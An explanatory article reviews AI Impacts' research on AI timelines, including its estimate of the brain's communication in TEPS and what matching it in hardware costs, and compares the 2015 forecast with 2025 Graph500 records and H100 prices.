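# AI Impacts' research on AI timelines, 2014 to 2019: its estimates, its data and how they held up

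## What AI Impacts was and how its evidence was meant to bear on timelines

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually that of humans. AI Impacts is a small research project that collects evidence for such estimates. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014. Over the next five years the project estimated how much computing and communication the human brain does, what the same work would cost on computers, how fast that cost was falling, and how quickly better methods were improving AI. It also surveyed AI researchers and searched the history of technology for sudden jumps.

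### The project

Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, was a part-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, when the project began. Christiano often collaborated with MIRI. According to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015), Grace and Christiano built the first version of the site themselves, and an earmarked donation then paid for a sturdier one.

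The site grew out of an attempt to write arguments as outlines. In Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, Grace recalled that she and Christiano had been building these outlines, which they called structured cases. Each put a claim such as "AI is risky" at the top, with supporting claims indented underneath and further support under each of those. A reader who rejected the conclusion could trace the disagreement to the premise that caused it. The outlines were hard to write and annoying to look at, so the project gave each claim its own web page, with a takeaway at the top and the support below.

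AI Impacts therefore broke large questions into smaller ones. Grace (2015) gave an example in *The AI Impacts Blog*. To learn whether AI will pass human level suddenly or gradually, one can ask whether AI software often makes sudden progress, then when any technology does, and then why explosives did when nuclear weapons arrived. She described the result as a brief encyclopedia that AI Impacts would revise as investigations and debates continued. The blog announced the more interesting findings before they got lost among the encyclopedia's pages. It carried 27 posts in 2015, on subjects including hardware prices, old surveys of AI experts, and penicillin as a treatment for syphilis.

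The pages were short by design. Grace told Filan that a rough calculation often provides most of what a discussion is missing, and that it is usually best to then move on to another question and return only if somebody needs a more precise number. She contrasted this with academic work, which in her impression tends to start from a good method and look for questions that suit it. AI Impacts started from the question and used whatever method it could find, "which is often a bad method", because no good one existed. By 2021 the encyclopedia still lacked many of the high-level pages needed to make sense of the low-level ones.

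AI Impacts did this work with little money. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Together these grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave $32,000 in 2016 and another $100,000 in 2018 to last two years. The four grants total about $190,000. In the podcast interview *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Grace said AI Impacts had about two full-time staff plus contractors. She thought a problem of this size needed something closer to the effort that goes into predicting climate change, which Wiblin and Harris put at hundreds of millions of dollars.

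### The dates on offer

In 2015 there were many predicted dates for human-level AI but little basis for choosing among them. AI Impacts described public discussion of such questions as highly fragmented and of limited credibility. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) set a low bar for what counted as an analysis and still found only a few. She told Wiblin and Harris three years later that most other forecasts were numbers somebody had made up on a single occasion, though she allowed that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had put more thought into his. She thought people were wrong to take the failure of casual guesses as proof that nobody could forecast AI, because hardly anyone had seriously tried.

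She and Christiano instead wanted separate inputs that others could check. If someone derives a date of 2045 from an estimate of the brain's computing power and a rate at which computers get cheaper, a critic can correct either one without changing the other, which isn't possible when someone simply names the year.

About half of the analyses on Grace's list worked from hardware, and she summarized their common method. They calculated how much computation the brain does, extrapolated the falling cost of computers to find the year when that much computing would become cheap, and added a guess at how much longer the software would take. She called this a reasonable start that probably gave wildly inaccurate dates, partly because each step was rough and partly because the method made a doubtful assumption about how hardware and software relate.

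### Why the hardware date might matter, and why it might not

AI Impacts used "human-level hardware" to mean hardware that does as much computing as a human brain at no more than the cost of a human worker, which it put at about $100 an hour. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace 2015) described two extreme possibilities. In one, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, so human-level AI follows almost at once when somebody has enough hardware and puts a little effort into the software. In the other, the brain depends on algorithmic secrets so large that making up for them with raw computation would take unimaginably large warehouses of machines. Human-level AI should therefore arrive close to human-level hardware if hardware matters most, but the hardware date would be little help in predicting it if software matters most.

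Grace thought the truth most likely lay between the extremes, and she illustrated this with the board game Go. MoGo, a strong Go program of the time, could match a weaker program called FatMan while simulating far fewer continuations of the game, so FatMan needed more hardware to play equally well. If software in general behaves like this, the amount of hardware that human-level AI requires depends on how good the software is. Human-level AI could come from clever software on modest machines, crude software on enormous machines, or any combination in between.

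A forecaster who applied the recipe to chess would have expected computers to match people once they had as much computing power as a brain. Computers matched people much earlier, because programmers wrote software that played chess more efficiently than the brain does. The brain did not evolve to play chess, but Grace pointed out that it did not obviously evolve to do AI research either, so computers might also learn to do AI research, which could cause explosive economic growth, with less computing power than a brain has.

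The date when human-level hardware arrives would be a good guide to when human-level AI arrives if much more sophisticated software saved only a little hardware, because programmers of very different skill would then all need roughly a brain's worth of computing. It would be a poor guide if slightly more sophisticated software saved a lot of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and her only data came from chess and Go, which are not much like general intelligence. She concluded that the arrival of human-level hardware raised the chance of human-level AI only moderately.

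The frontier might also be the wrong model. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of possible projects on hardware and software, gives several ways it could fail, including that performance might depend strongly on other things, such as the available training data. The list also proposes ways to investigate. Solving a problem from the 1980s again with modern methods on 1980s hardware would take about 2,000 hours. Using existing performance records to separate the gains due to faster machines from those due to better programs would take about 100 hours, and interviewing researchers about 20. AI Impacts gave this work high priority because whether hardware or software drives progress determines which other evidence is worth collecting. Chip prices, for example, are very useful to a forecaster if hardware drives progress, but much less so if software does.

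### What it would mean to pass the threshold

Waiting is another way to find out how much hardware matters. Grace argued that if hardware reached human level and nothing much happened afterwards, people could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important and start to doubt similar views.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that hardware matters most and that software does. She gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years of human-level hardware if hardware matters most, and a 10% chance if software does. If those ten years pass without human-level AI, which had a 20% chance of happening in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, her confidence that hardware matters most should drop from 50% to about 18%. It would drop much less if she had expected a long delay for software in either case.

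Evidence that hardware is close to human level tends to shorten AI timelines, while proof that it passed that level long ago may lengthen them. Both effects applied to AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which gave a 30% chance that hardware had already reached human level. The project counted this as some evidence against the importance of hardware, but judged that on balance human-level AI was likely to come sooner than otherwise expected.

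The weak point is that nobody could be sure where the threshold lay. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the earlier estimates she had found for the brain's computing differed by something like ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten billion. With a gap that wide, someone who thinks hardware matters most can always explain the absence of human-level AI by saying that the brain does more computing than the forecaster supposed. This is why so much of the project's early work was about the brain.

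### The quantities and their units

The argument depends on five quantities: how much computation the brain performs, what computing costs, how fast that cost falls, how much someone would pay for the computing, and how fast AI methods improve.

The computing power of both brains and computers is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. AI Impacts also used TEPS, or traversed edges per second, which measures how fast a machine moves information. In the TEPS benchmark, a computer follows the lines, called edges, that join points in a large network, and its score is the number of edges it follows each second. AI Impacts made its own brain estimate in TEPS because communication between parts often limits the performance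 of big computers, and because signals between neurons are easier to count than "computations" in a brain. Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys, measured, for example, in FLOPS per dollar.

From these a waiting time follows. AI Impacts wrote it as

T = log<sub>R</sub>(H/C)

where T is the number of years until human-level hardware, H is the price-performance at which a machine matches a human worker, C is the price-performance of hardware today, and R is the factor by which price-performance grows each year. The logarithm counts how many times one must multiply by R to close the gap between C and H.

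Suppose a brain's worth of computing costs $100,000 an hour and a worker costs $100 an hour. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. If price-performance rises tenfold every 4 years, which means R is about 1.78, the gap closes in 12 years. If a tenfold rise takes 12 years, it closes in 36.

Errors in the brain estimate have a fairly small effect on the formula's date when hardware improves quickly. At a tenfold gain every four years, being wrong about the brain by a factor of ten moves the date by only four years. Grace relied on this in 2015 when she converted an old brain estimate from one measure of computer speed to another and accepted a rough match. At a tenfold gain every twelve years, the same error moves the date by twelve years. A slower fall in prices also pushes the date back, and *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute,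 gives this as a reason to expect AI later if hardware progress slows. How much later depends on how much hardware matters.

The answer also depends on how much somebody would pay. Forecasters often asked when a brain's worth of hardware would cost $1,000, a price so low that somebody would surely buy it. Grace objected that somebody would build human-level AI just as promptly for a million dollars, and that the higher price brought the date forward by around fifteen years. By 2018 she had gone further, telling Wiblin and Harris that somebody might pay for the first such system even when it cost far more than the person it replaced. The formula also counts only the hourly cost of running a brain-sized computation. It leaves out the large expense of training compute, the total number of operations that go into making an AI system.

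### How much weight Grace gave the evidence

Grace worked on AI timelines professionally but was reluctant to state one. When Wiblin and Harris asked her in 2018 when she expected AI to reach particular abilities, she called herself "pretty agnostic". The project had worked mostly on low-level matters such as hardware prices, and nobody there had yet combined them into a good forecast, which would take a lot more effort. Until then, she thought her own views were about as uninformed as those of someone who did not study the subject.

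She had more confidence in the method. She recalled research finding that experts forecast poorly compared with simple models and straight-line extrapolation, and she took this as a reason to extrapolate in straight lines. She also said that people forget how much they predict well because easy predictions, such as roughly what Oxford's climate will be in five years, earn no credit. Computer chess seemed to her a similar case. Programs improved fairly steadily for decades, so someone plotting their progress could have predicted well in advance that they would beat the best human players. She thought the easy parts of AI forecasting would give the hard parts some structure, though they would not settle them. She put much less weight on asking machine-learning researchers for dates, although the project's survey of them drew more attention than anything else it had done.

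By 2021, Grace valued the work more for its facts than for her interpretation of them. She told Filan that a project does the most good when it adds something empirical to what people know, because readers who would never trust her overall judgement can still fit a new fact into their own. She admitted that the low-level findings were hard to use for anyone who wasn't also working on the larger questions. She also doubted that a better estimate of when AI would arrive would help much. Learning that AI was twice as likely to arrive soon as people had thought would give them roughly one bit of information about what to do, and she suspected that a clearer picture of how events would unfold might be more useful.

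## How much communication the brain does

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) put the human brain at between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS. The fastest computer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored about 23 trillion, near the bottom of that range. The estimate for the brain is its number of synapses multiplied by how often an average synapse carries a signal. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals, brief electrical pulses called spikes, to another.

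### Why measure communication

Communication often limits large computers because moving numbers between processors and memory can take more time or energy than doing arithmetic on them. The problem grows with size, because doubling the number of processors more than doubles the connections they need to reach one another quickly. It has persisted since 2015. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules of energy, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, over 60,000 times as much.

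AI Impacts suspected that communication limits the brain too, because the brain is a very large computer and devotes substantial energy and tissue to wiring. The project calculated that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication, mainly along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes to other neurons. White matter, which consists of long-distance axons in fatty insulation, makes up about half the human brain, according to *Making BREAD* (2019). If communication were of little use, the brain should have evolved to use that energy and tissue for something else.

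This is good evidence that communication is valuable to the brain, but weaker evidence that it is the main limit. An efficient brain would balance its resources so that a little more of any one would be about equally useful. It could therefore devote a lot to wiring and be just as short of other things. AI Impacts also acknowledged that a machine with a different design might have a different limit.

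Communication was also easier to measure than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication and can be counted more easily than computations, which nobody knows in detail how the brain represents. Forecasts based on the computing speed of general-purpose chips could also give dates that are too late, because a chip designed for one kind of calculation can be far faster. AI Impacts expected custom hardware to speed up communication much less, though it had not investigated this.

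The TEPS figure is only partly independent of earlier brain estimates by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, though AI Impacts presented it as relatively independent of them. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) found that the most common method in earlier work was to multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate and assign some amount of computation to each spike. Kurzweil did roughly this in 1999, with 100 trillion connections and 200 calculations per second for each. The TEPS estimate also uses the number of synapses and a firing rate, so a mistake in the number of synapses would make both estimates wrong. The TEPS estimate is much more independent of Moravec's, which scaled up from the retina. AI Impacts added a far lower firing rate and a unit in which people had already measured supercomputers.

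### How the benchmark works

Computers' TEPS scores come from a test called Graph 500. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, that are joined by edges. The specification by Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, starts with a program that generates a large random graph with 16 times as many edges as nodes. Since every edge has two ends, an average of 32 edges meet at each node. The program then shuffles the nodes' numbers and the order of the edges, so that a computer can't save time by storing neighbours next to each other.

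The computer picks 64 starting nodes at random and runs a separate search from each. Each search is breadth-first: the computer visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then all the neighbours of those, and continues outward until it has reached every node it can. For each node, it records which neighbour it reached that node from, and a checking program uses this record to confirm that the search was correct. A machine that searches a graph of 16 million edges in a hundredth of a second scores 1.6 billion TEPS. The search involves very little arithmetic, so the score depends mostly on how quickly the machine can retrieve data scattered across its memory.

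A brain can't run this test, but it is already a network, so AI Impacts treated each neuron as a node and each synapse as an edge, and counted an edge as traversed whenever a spike crossed it. The analogy is loose because a computer with a given score can load and search any graph, while a brain has only its own. AI Impacts therefore suggested reading the figure as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and their firing.

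### How many synapses

In *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), AI Impacts started from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because it knew of no convincing counts for other regions. The neocortex has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses in total. Wikipedia at the time gave 700 trillion for the whole brain, apparently because someone had applied the neocortical average to all 100 billion of the brain's neurons.

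AI Impacts estimated the number of synapses in the whole brain from the number in the neocortex, using the neocortex's shares of brain volume and energy use as proxies for its share of synapses. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, which implies that the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex. It uses about 44% of the brain's energy, which implies about 2.3 times as many. The resulting estimate is 180 trillion to 320 trillion synapses.

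That range is too narrow because it includes uncertainty about the rest of the brain but not about the neocortex, even though the textbook figures AI Impacts cited for the cerebral cortex ran from 60 trillion to 240 trillion synapses. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) assumed 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a neocortex of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which gives about 330 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone.

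A more recent count is much lower. throwup238, a commenter on a technology forum, quoted a report on a 3D map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. At that density, Lennie's neocortex would hold about 70 trillion synapses, half of what AI Impacts assumed. This suggests that AI Impacts' figure could as easily be too high as too low, though one cubic millimetre is too small a sample to overturn the older counts. With neocortical counts from 70 trillion to 330 trillion and the same two multipliers, the whole brain would have about 90 trillion to 760 trillion synapses. Carlsmith used a similar range, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

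### How often neurons fire

The firing rate was harder to estimate. Popular sources gave figures from less than 1 to 200 spikes per second, mostly without references. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) estimated an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

Direct recordings tend to overestimate average firing rates because researchers can miss neurons that rarely fire. Around 90% of neurons may be quiet enough to be missed, in which case an average over the detected neurons is about ten times too high. One study of visual cortex found averages of about 3 to 4 spikes per second in anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. The researchers had recorded only cells that responded to visual stimuli, so AI Impacts divided by ten and got roughly 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second. The correction is crude because the share of silent neurons varies a lot between brain regions.

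An energy budget avoids the problem, because quiet neurons use fuel too. Lennie worked out how many spikes the human cortex can afford. The calculation counts molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy:

- Brain scans show how fast the cortex burns glucose, and this rate supplies about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> molecules of ATP per minute.
- About half of that, 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, drives the pumps that keep sodium and potassium in balance across cell membranes. The evidence is that a drug which stops the pumps cuts energy use by about 50%.
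- The pumps need 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> just to maintain resting cells, which leaves about 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> per minute for spikes.
- Each spike costs the pumps about 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> molecules, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons.

The average rate is therefore

3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> / (60 × 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or about one spike every six seconds. Lennie gives a slightly higher total cost per spike elsewhere, 2.4 × 10<sup>9</sup>, and AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) took the difference for a small error. It isn't one. The higher figure includes the cost of releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, which the pumps don't pay.

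The subtraction in the third step is the weak point. The energy for spikes is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. Lennie calculated that if the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they used 60% it would rise to 0.30. The highest published figure for glucose use would raise the rate to 0.51. Setting several inputs together to values that reduce the energy each spike needs or increase the energy available brought it to 0.94.

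The brain probably doesn't have enough energy to sustain much higher averages. By Lennie's best estimates, a cortex that averaged 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. This is strong evidence against the popular averages of 10 or 100 spikes per second, though individual neurons can fire that fast for short periods.

AI Impacts then extended the cortical rate to the whole brain. It assumed that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its firing rate, and that the neocortex has 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. This gave 0.29 spikes per second, or 1.82 if cortical neurons fire once a second. But the two shares are inconsistent, because Lennie calculated the 44% for a neocortex that he put at about 37% of the brain. The 80% comes from a different method of measurement, which gave the neocortex about twice the volume.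 Using 37% throughout lowers the whole-brain rate to about 0.13 spikes per second, or 0.84 if cortical neurons fire once a second.

The formula is doubtful because it assumes that all energy use rises and falls with firing, whereas Lennie attributes only 13% of the cortex's energy use to the ion movements that spikes cause. It also assumes that a spike uses the same amount of energy per unit of volume everywhere. *Impact of Inhibition of Glutamine and Alanine Transport* (2022) reports that the receptors that receive signals at synapses use about 50% of the signalling energy in the cerebral cortex and about 22% in the cerebellum.

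Other evidence points to more frequent firing than Lennie estimated. Lennie scaled up the energy cost of a spike from a budget for the rat brain by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, who assumed that sodium flow into the cell was four times the theoretical minimum. *Synapses* (2022) traces this assumption to the giant axons of squid, which waste more energy than those of vertebrates. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) describes later measurements in which the flow was only about 25% above the minimum. Using that figure in Lennie's calculation raises the cortical rate from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second. The same review says older budgets may have underestimated the energy cost of recycling at synapses, which would lower the rate again.

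The share of energy that goes to spikes is also in dispute. *The restless brain* (2015) reports estimates that 60% to 80% of the brain's energy supports signalling driven by spikes, though it urges caution about their basis. If that were true of the cortex and Lennie were right about how much energy each spike uses, the average neuron would fire about 0.7 to 1 times a second. AI Impacts had made a similar check and found that even if nearly all the energy went to signalling, Lennie's rate would be too low by a factor of only about eight.

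It is also uncertain how much more energy a spike uses in a human than in a rat. Lennie estimated that it uses 3.3 times as much, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If Lennie's ratio is right, human neurons must fire less often than rat neurons to use a similar amount of energy, but they could fire more often than that if human spikes use less energy than he thought.

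After all these corrections, the average is between roughly 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. The range of 0.1 to 2 therefore looks sound, though the average is probably in the lower half.

### Multiplying the two

The low estimate is 180 trillion synapses carrying 0.1 spikes per second each, or 18 trillion TEPS. The high estimate is 320 trillion synapses carrying 2 spikes per second each, or 640 trillion TEPS. The high estimate is about 36 times the low one, mostly because the firing rate varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse count varies by less than a factor of 2.

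Multiplying the highest synapse count by the highest firing rate probably overstates the top of the range. A spike uses energy at every synapse it reaches, so a brain with more synapses can sustain fewer spikes on the same energy supply. Carlsmith noted that the energy budget might rule out some combinations of the two. AI Impacts took its firing rate from Lennie, who assumed 17,500 synapses per cortical neuron in his energy budget, but took its synapse count from a source that gave 7,000. With 7,000 synapses, each spike uses less energy, and Lennie's method gives about 0.24 spikes per second instead of 0.16. The neocortex alone would then do about 34 trillion TEPS, compared with about 53 trillion using both of Lennie's own figures. The disagreement over synapses therefore affects the answer less than it first appears to, because a higher count implies a lower firing rate, which partly offsets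 it.

Carlsmith estimated a somewhat wider range, between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion spikes through synapses per second. He assumed that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, based partly on Lennie's paper and AI Impacts' review, so his estimate is not an independent check on theirs. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 times per second. If the average were 10, AI Impacts' synapse count would imply 1,800 trillion to 3,200 trillion TEPS, up to five times the top of its range, but Lennie's energy budget would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

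### How closely a brain resembles the benchmark

A correct count of spikes through synapses is useful for comparing the brain with a computer only if a spike crossing a synapse is much like a computer following an edge in a graph. AI Impacts listed several ways it might not be.

The count leaves out communication inside neurons, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. Signals from thousands of synapses meet in a neuron's branches, or dendrites, and may interact there before they affect whether it fires. A computer that had to reproduce those interactions would move more information than the TEPS figure allows for. AI Impacts was more concerned with long-distance communication, which is the most likely to be a bottleneck and takes place almost entirely between neurons.

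Neurons also exchange slower chemical signals. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, and some glia take part in signalling, though scientists long regarded them as support tissue. AI Impacts judged that glia might increase the brain's capacity for signalling by a small factor. One reason to expect no more than that is their low energy use. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

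A spike might carry more information than an edge traversal, because its exact timing can matter. One of the project's researchers expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to the message. The benchmark's rules support this view, since Bader and colleagues require at least 48 bits for each node's number, while placing a spike within a second to the nearest millisecond takes only about 10 bits.

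Counting only successful transmissions, by contrast, would lower the TEPS figure, because a synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass the signal on when a spike arrives. Lennie assumed this happens half the time, while noting that measured failure rates near body temperature were below 20%. The reduction would be between a fifth and a half.

The estimate also assumes that a computer simulating the brain does work only when a spike arrives. A program that checked every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would follow hundreds or thousands of times as many edges.

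The calculation also uses the average firing rate of neurons in place of the average rate at which synapses carry spikes, which AI Impacts wanted but found too hard to discover (Grace 2015, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*). The two averages differ if neurons that fire more often have more or fewer outgoing synapses than the rest. Suppose a tenth of neurons fire 5 times a second and the rest never fire, which gives an average of 0.5 times a second. If the active neurons each have twice as many outgoing synapses as the silent ones, the average synapse carries 0.9 spikes a second, and the TEPS figure nearly doubles. If they have half as many, the TEPS figure falls by almost half.

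AI Impacts argued that the number of edges per node, seemingly the most serious difference between the brain and the benchmark, hardly matters, because the time a breadth-first search takes depends on the total number of edges and not on how they are divided among nodes. An average neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 edges, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses, while a node in the benchmark has 32. But the brain has only about 100 billion neurons, compared with 2.2 trillion nodes in the largest graph anyone had used. In practice, AI Impacts expected the time per edge to rise with the logarithm of the number of edges, since a bigger graph needs longer labels. The brain has roughly five to nine times as many edges as that largest benchmark graph, so by this rule each edge would take only 5% to 7% longer to follow.

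A computer could match the brain in TEPS and still not have room to store a graph the size of the brain's network. The benchmark's standard format for edge lists uses 16 bytes per edge, so a list of the brain's synapses would take up about 3 to 5 petabytes. The largest graph on the 2014 list took up a little over half a petabyte.

A computer that matched the brain's TEPS on the benchmark would probably follow edges faster in a network wired like a brain. AI Impacts later estimated that the brain contains about 850,000 kilometres of wiring, and McCaslin (2018) reported that long-range fibres probably account for only about 20% of the total length. Most of the rest consists of local connections, which average 680 microns. A computer could therefore store neighbouring neurons together and do much of its work without sending data far, which the benchmark prevents by shuffling its graph. However,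 AI Impacts had not compared the brain's pattern of connections with the benchmark's in depth.

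## What brain-level communication would cost, and how that forecast turned out

In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that a brain's worth of TEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It expected the price to fall to $100 an hour, about the cost of a human worker, between 2022 and 2029. That forecast implied a fall of about 400-fold by late 2025, but the actual fall was probably closer to tenfold.

### The price of a billion TEPS

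AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* starts from the eight highest-scoring computers on the Graph 500, the public list that ranks machines by TEPS. The project found prices for five of them, mostly from second-hand sources, and assumed these covered only the hardware. It spread each price over five years, the age at which the Roadrunner supercomputer went out of service. It added electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rate some industrial users paid in parts of Canada, because the aim was to find how cheaply someone could run such a machine.

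For Sequoia, the fastest of the five, the calculation goes as follows:

- The purchase price of $250 million comes to $5,704 an hour over five years.
- Sequoia drew 7,890 kilowatts, which costs about $394 an hour.
- The total of $6,098 an hour bought 23,751 GTEPS, where one GTEPS is a billion TEPS. One GTEPS for one hour, or a GTEPS-hour, therefore cost about $0.26.

Some of the machines had run the benchmark on only part of their hardware, which made them look too expensive. Tianhe-2 in China had used 6% of its processor cores. AI Impacts corrected for this by multiplying each machine's cost by the share of its cores used. The correction is rough because a supercomputer with 6% of the cores wouldn't cost exactly 6% as much, but it brought Tianhe-2's figure close to Sequoia's.

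| Machine | Score (GTEPS) | Price (millions) | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Scaled by cores used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 23,751 | $250 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| K computer | 19,585 | $1,000 | $1.20 | $1.13 |
| Mira | 14,982 | $50 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | $390 | $4.75 | $0.30 |
| Blue Joule | 1,427 | $55 | $0.91 | $0.46 |

AI Impacts chose Sequoia's figure of $0.26, although Mira's was the lowest, because it trusted Sequoia's price more. The laboratory that bought Sequoia stated the price after the purchase, while Mira's $50 million was a projection made before the purchase by an unknown source. The money for Mira came from a $180 million grant, and if Mira had used up most of it, its TEPS would have cost more than Sequoia's.

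The electricity figures support this choice. Mira and Sequoia had the same IBM design, and Mira drew exactly half as much power, so it was probably about half the size. If Mira had cost half as much as Sequoia, its TEPS would have cost about $0.20 per GTEPS-hour, much closer to Sequoia's figure than to $0.09.

AI Impacts also checked a much smaller machine, an iPad 3, which cost $349.99 and scored 0.0304 GTEPS. Spread over five years, that price also comes to $0.26 per GTEPS-hour before electricity. This suggested that the price per GTEPS-hour didn't depend much on the size of the computer, though one tablet is weak evidence.

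The estimate leaves out staff, buildings and software. AI Impacts found a presentation that put the total cost of a large supercomputer at more than five times the price of its hardware, but thought this figure was surprisingly high and probably irrelevant to running AI. If AI Impacts had multiplied its price estimate by five, its forecast dates would have been less than three years later, because it expected prices to fall so quickly.

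### From a price to a date

At $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, hardware that communicated as much as a brain cost about $4,700 an hour by the low estimate of 18 trillion TEPS and about $170,000 an hour by the high estimate of 640 trillion. AI Impacts calculated that the highest-paid chief executives earned about $12,000 an hour, so by the low estimate the hardware already cost less than the most expensive human workers. It cost 47 to 1,700 times as much as a worker paid $100 an hour, depending on the estimate.

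The project assumed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, which gives these waiting times:

4 × log<sub>10</sub>(47) ≈ 6.7 years

4 × log<sub>10</sub>(1,700) ≈ 12.9 years

AI Impacts put this at seven to thirteen years in one place and seven to fourteen in another. Counted from 2015, the longer range runs from 2022 to 2029. AI Impacts called the forecast highly uncertain and said it was fairly unsure of the growth rate.

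The forecast's growth rate came from FLOPS. The Graph 500 benchmark began only in 2010, and its short history was misleading. The top score rose about 3,000-fold in two years and then levelled off. Part of the rise came from people testing existing supercomputers for the first time. People were probably also learning to write better programs for the benchmark, since Sequoia and Mira had both run it by June 2012 with lower scores than they later achieved.

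AI Impacts therefore looked for a relationship between TEPS and FLOPS. The top eight machines on the Graph 500 also appeared on the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by FLOPS. After scaling for cores, these machines achieved around 1 to 2 GTEPS per trillion FLOPS, with a median of 1.9. FLOPS per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years, so the project assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow at the same rate.

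The similar ratios of TEPS to FLOPS in eight machines are weak evidence that the two rise together over decades, because the machines were in use at the same time and IBM's Blue Gene/Q design dominated the top of the list. The assumption about FLOPS was also doubtful. By 2017 the project had found a slower recent trend in computing prices, with a tenfold improvement taking 10 to 16 years. At that rate the same gap takes about 17 to 52 years to close, which moves the forecast from 2022–2029 to roughly 2032–2067. The growth rate now affects the date more than the brain estimate did in the original forecast, where a 36-fold uncertainty about the brain changed the date by only six years.

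### What a GTEPS-hour cost in 2025

Scores have risen a lot since Sequoia's 23.8 trillion TEPS. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, reached 137 trillion in May 2023, according to Graph500 (2023), and about 204 trillion in June 2025, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). In November 2025 NVIDIA took the record with 410 trillion TEPS, using eos-dfw, a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre run by the cloud company CoreWeave. The cluster still ranked first in June 2026, ahead of LineShine, a new Chinese machine, according to MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), the Japanese science ministry's summary of supercomputer rankings.

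The record is well inside AI Impacts' range for the brain and about 17 times Sequoia's score. Testing the forecast also requires a price, but NVIDIA gave no dollar figures. It claimed only that its machine had three times the performance per dollar of a comparable one. The calculations below therefore rely on two assumed chip prices, and they come from neither NVIDIA nor AI Impacts.

Each H100 in the record run contributed about 50 GTEPS. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a GTEPS-hour costs about $0.04, which is 6.5 times cheaper than in 2015. The drop would be 13-fold at a rent of $1 and about threefold at $4. Matching the brain's TEPS would take 360 H100s on the low estimate and about 12,800 on the high one, which would cost about $720 to $26,000 an hour at the $2 rent.

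Rent includes staff, buildings and the owner's profit, all of which AI Impacts left out. For a fairer comparison, suppose each chip costs $40,000 to buy, including its share of the servers and network. Over five years that comes to 91 cents an hour.

Electricity adds about 4 cents an hour per chip at the 2015 rate of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Dallas cluster has no published power reading, so this estimate uses another H100 machine, TSUBAME4.0 in Yokohama. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists TSUBAME4.0 at 394 kilowatts for 128 nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster). Each node holds four H100s, so the machine drew about 770 watts per chip. The total is then 95 cents an hour per chip, or $0.019 per GTEPS-hour.

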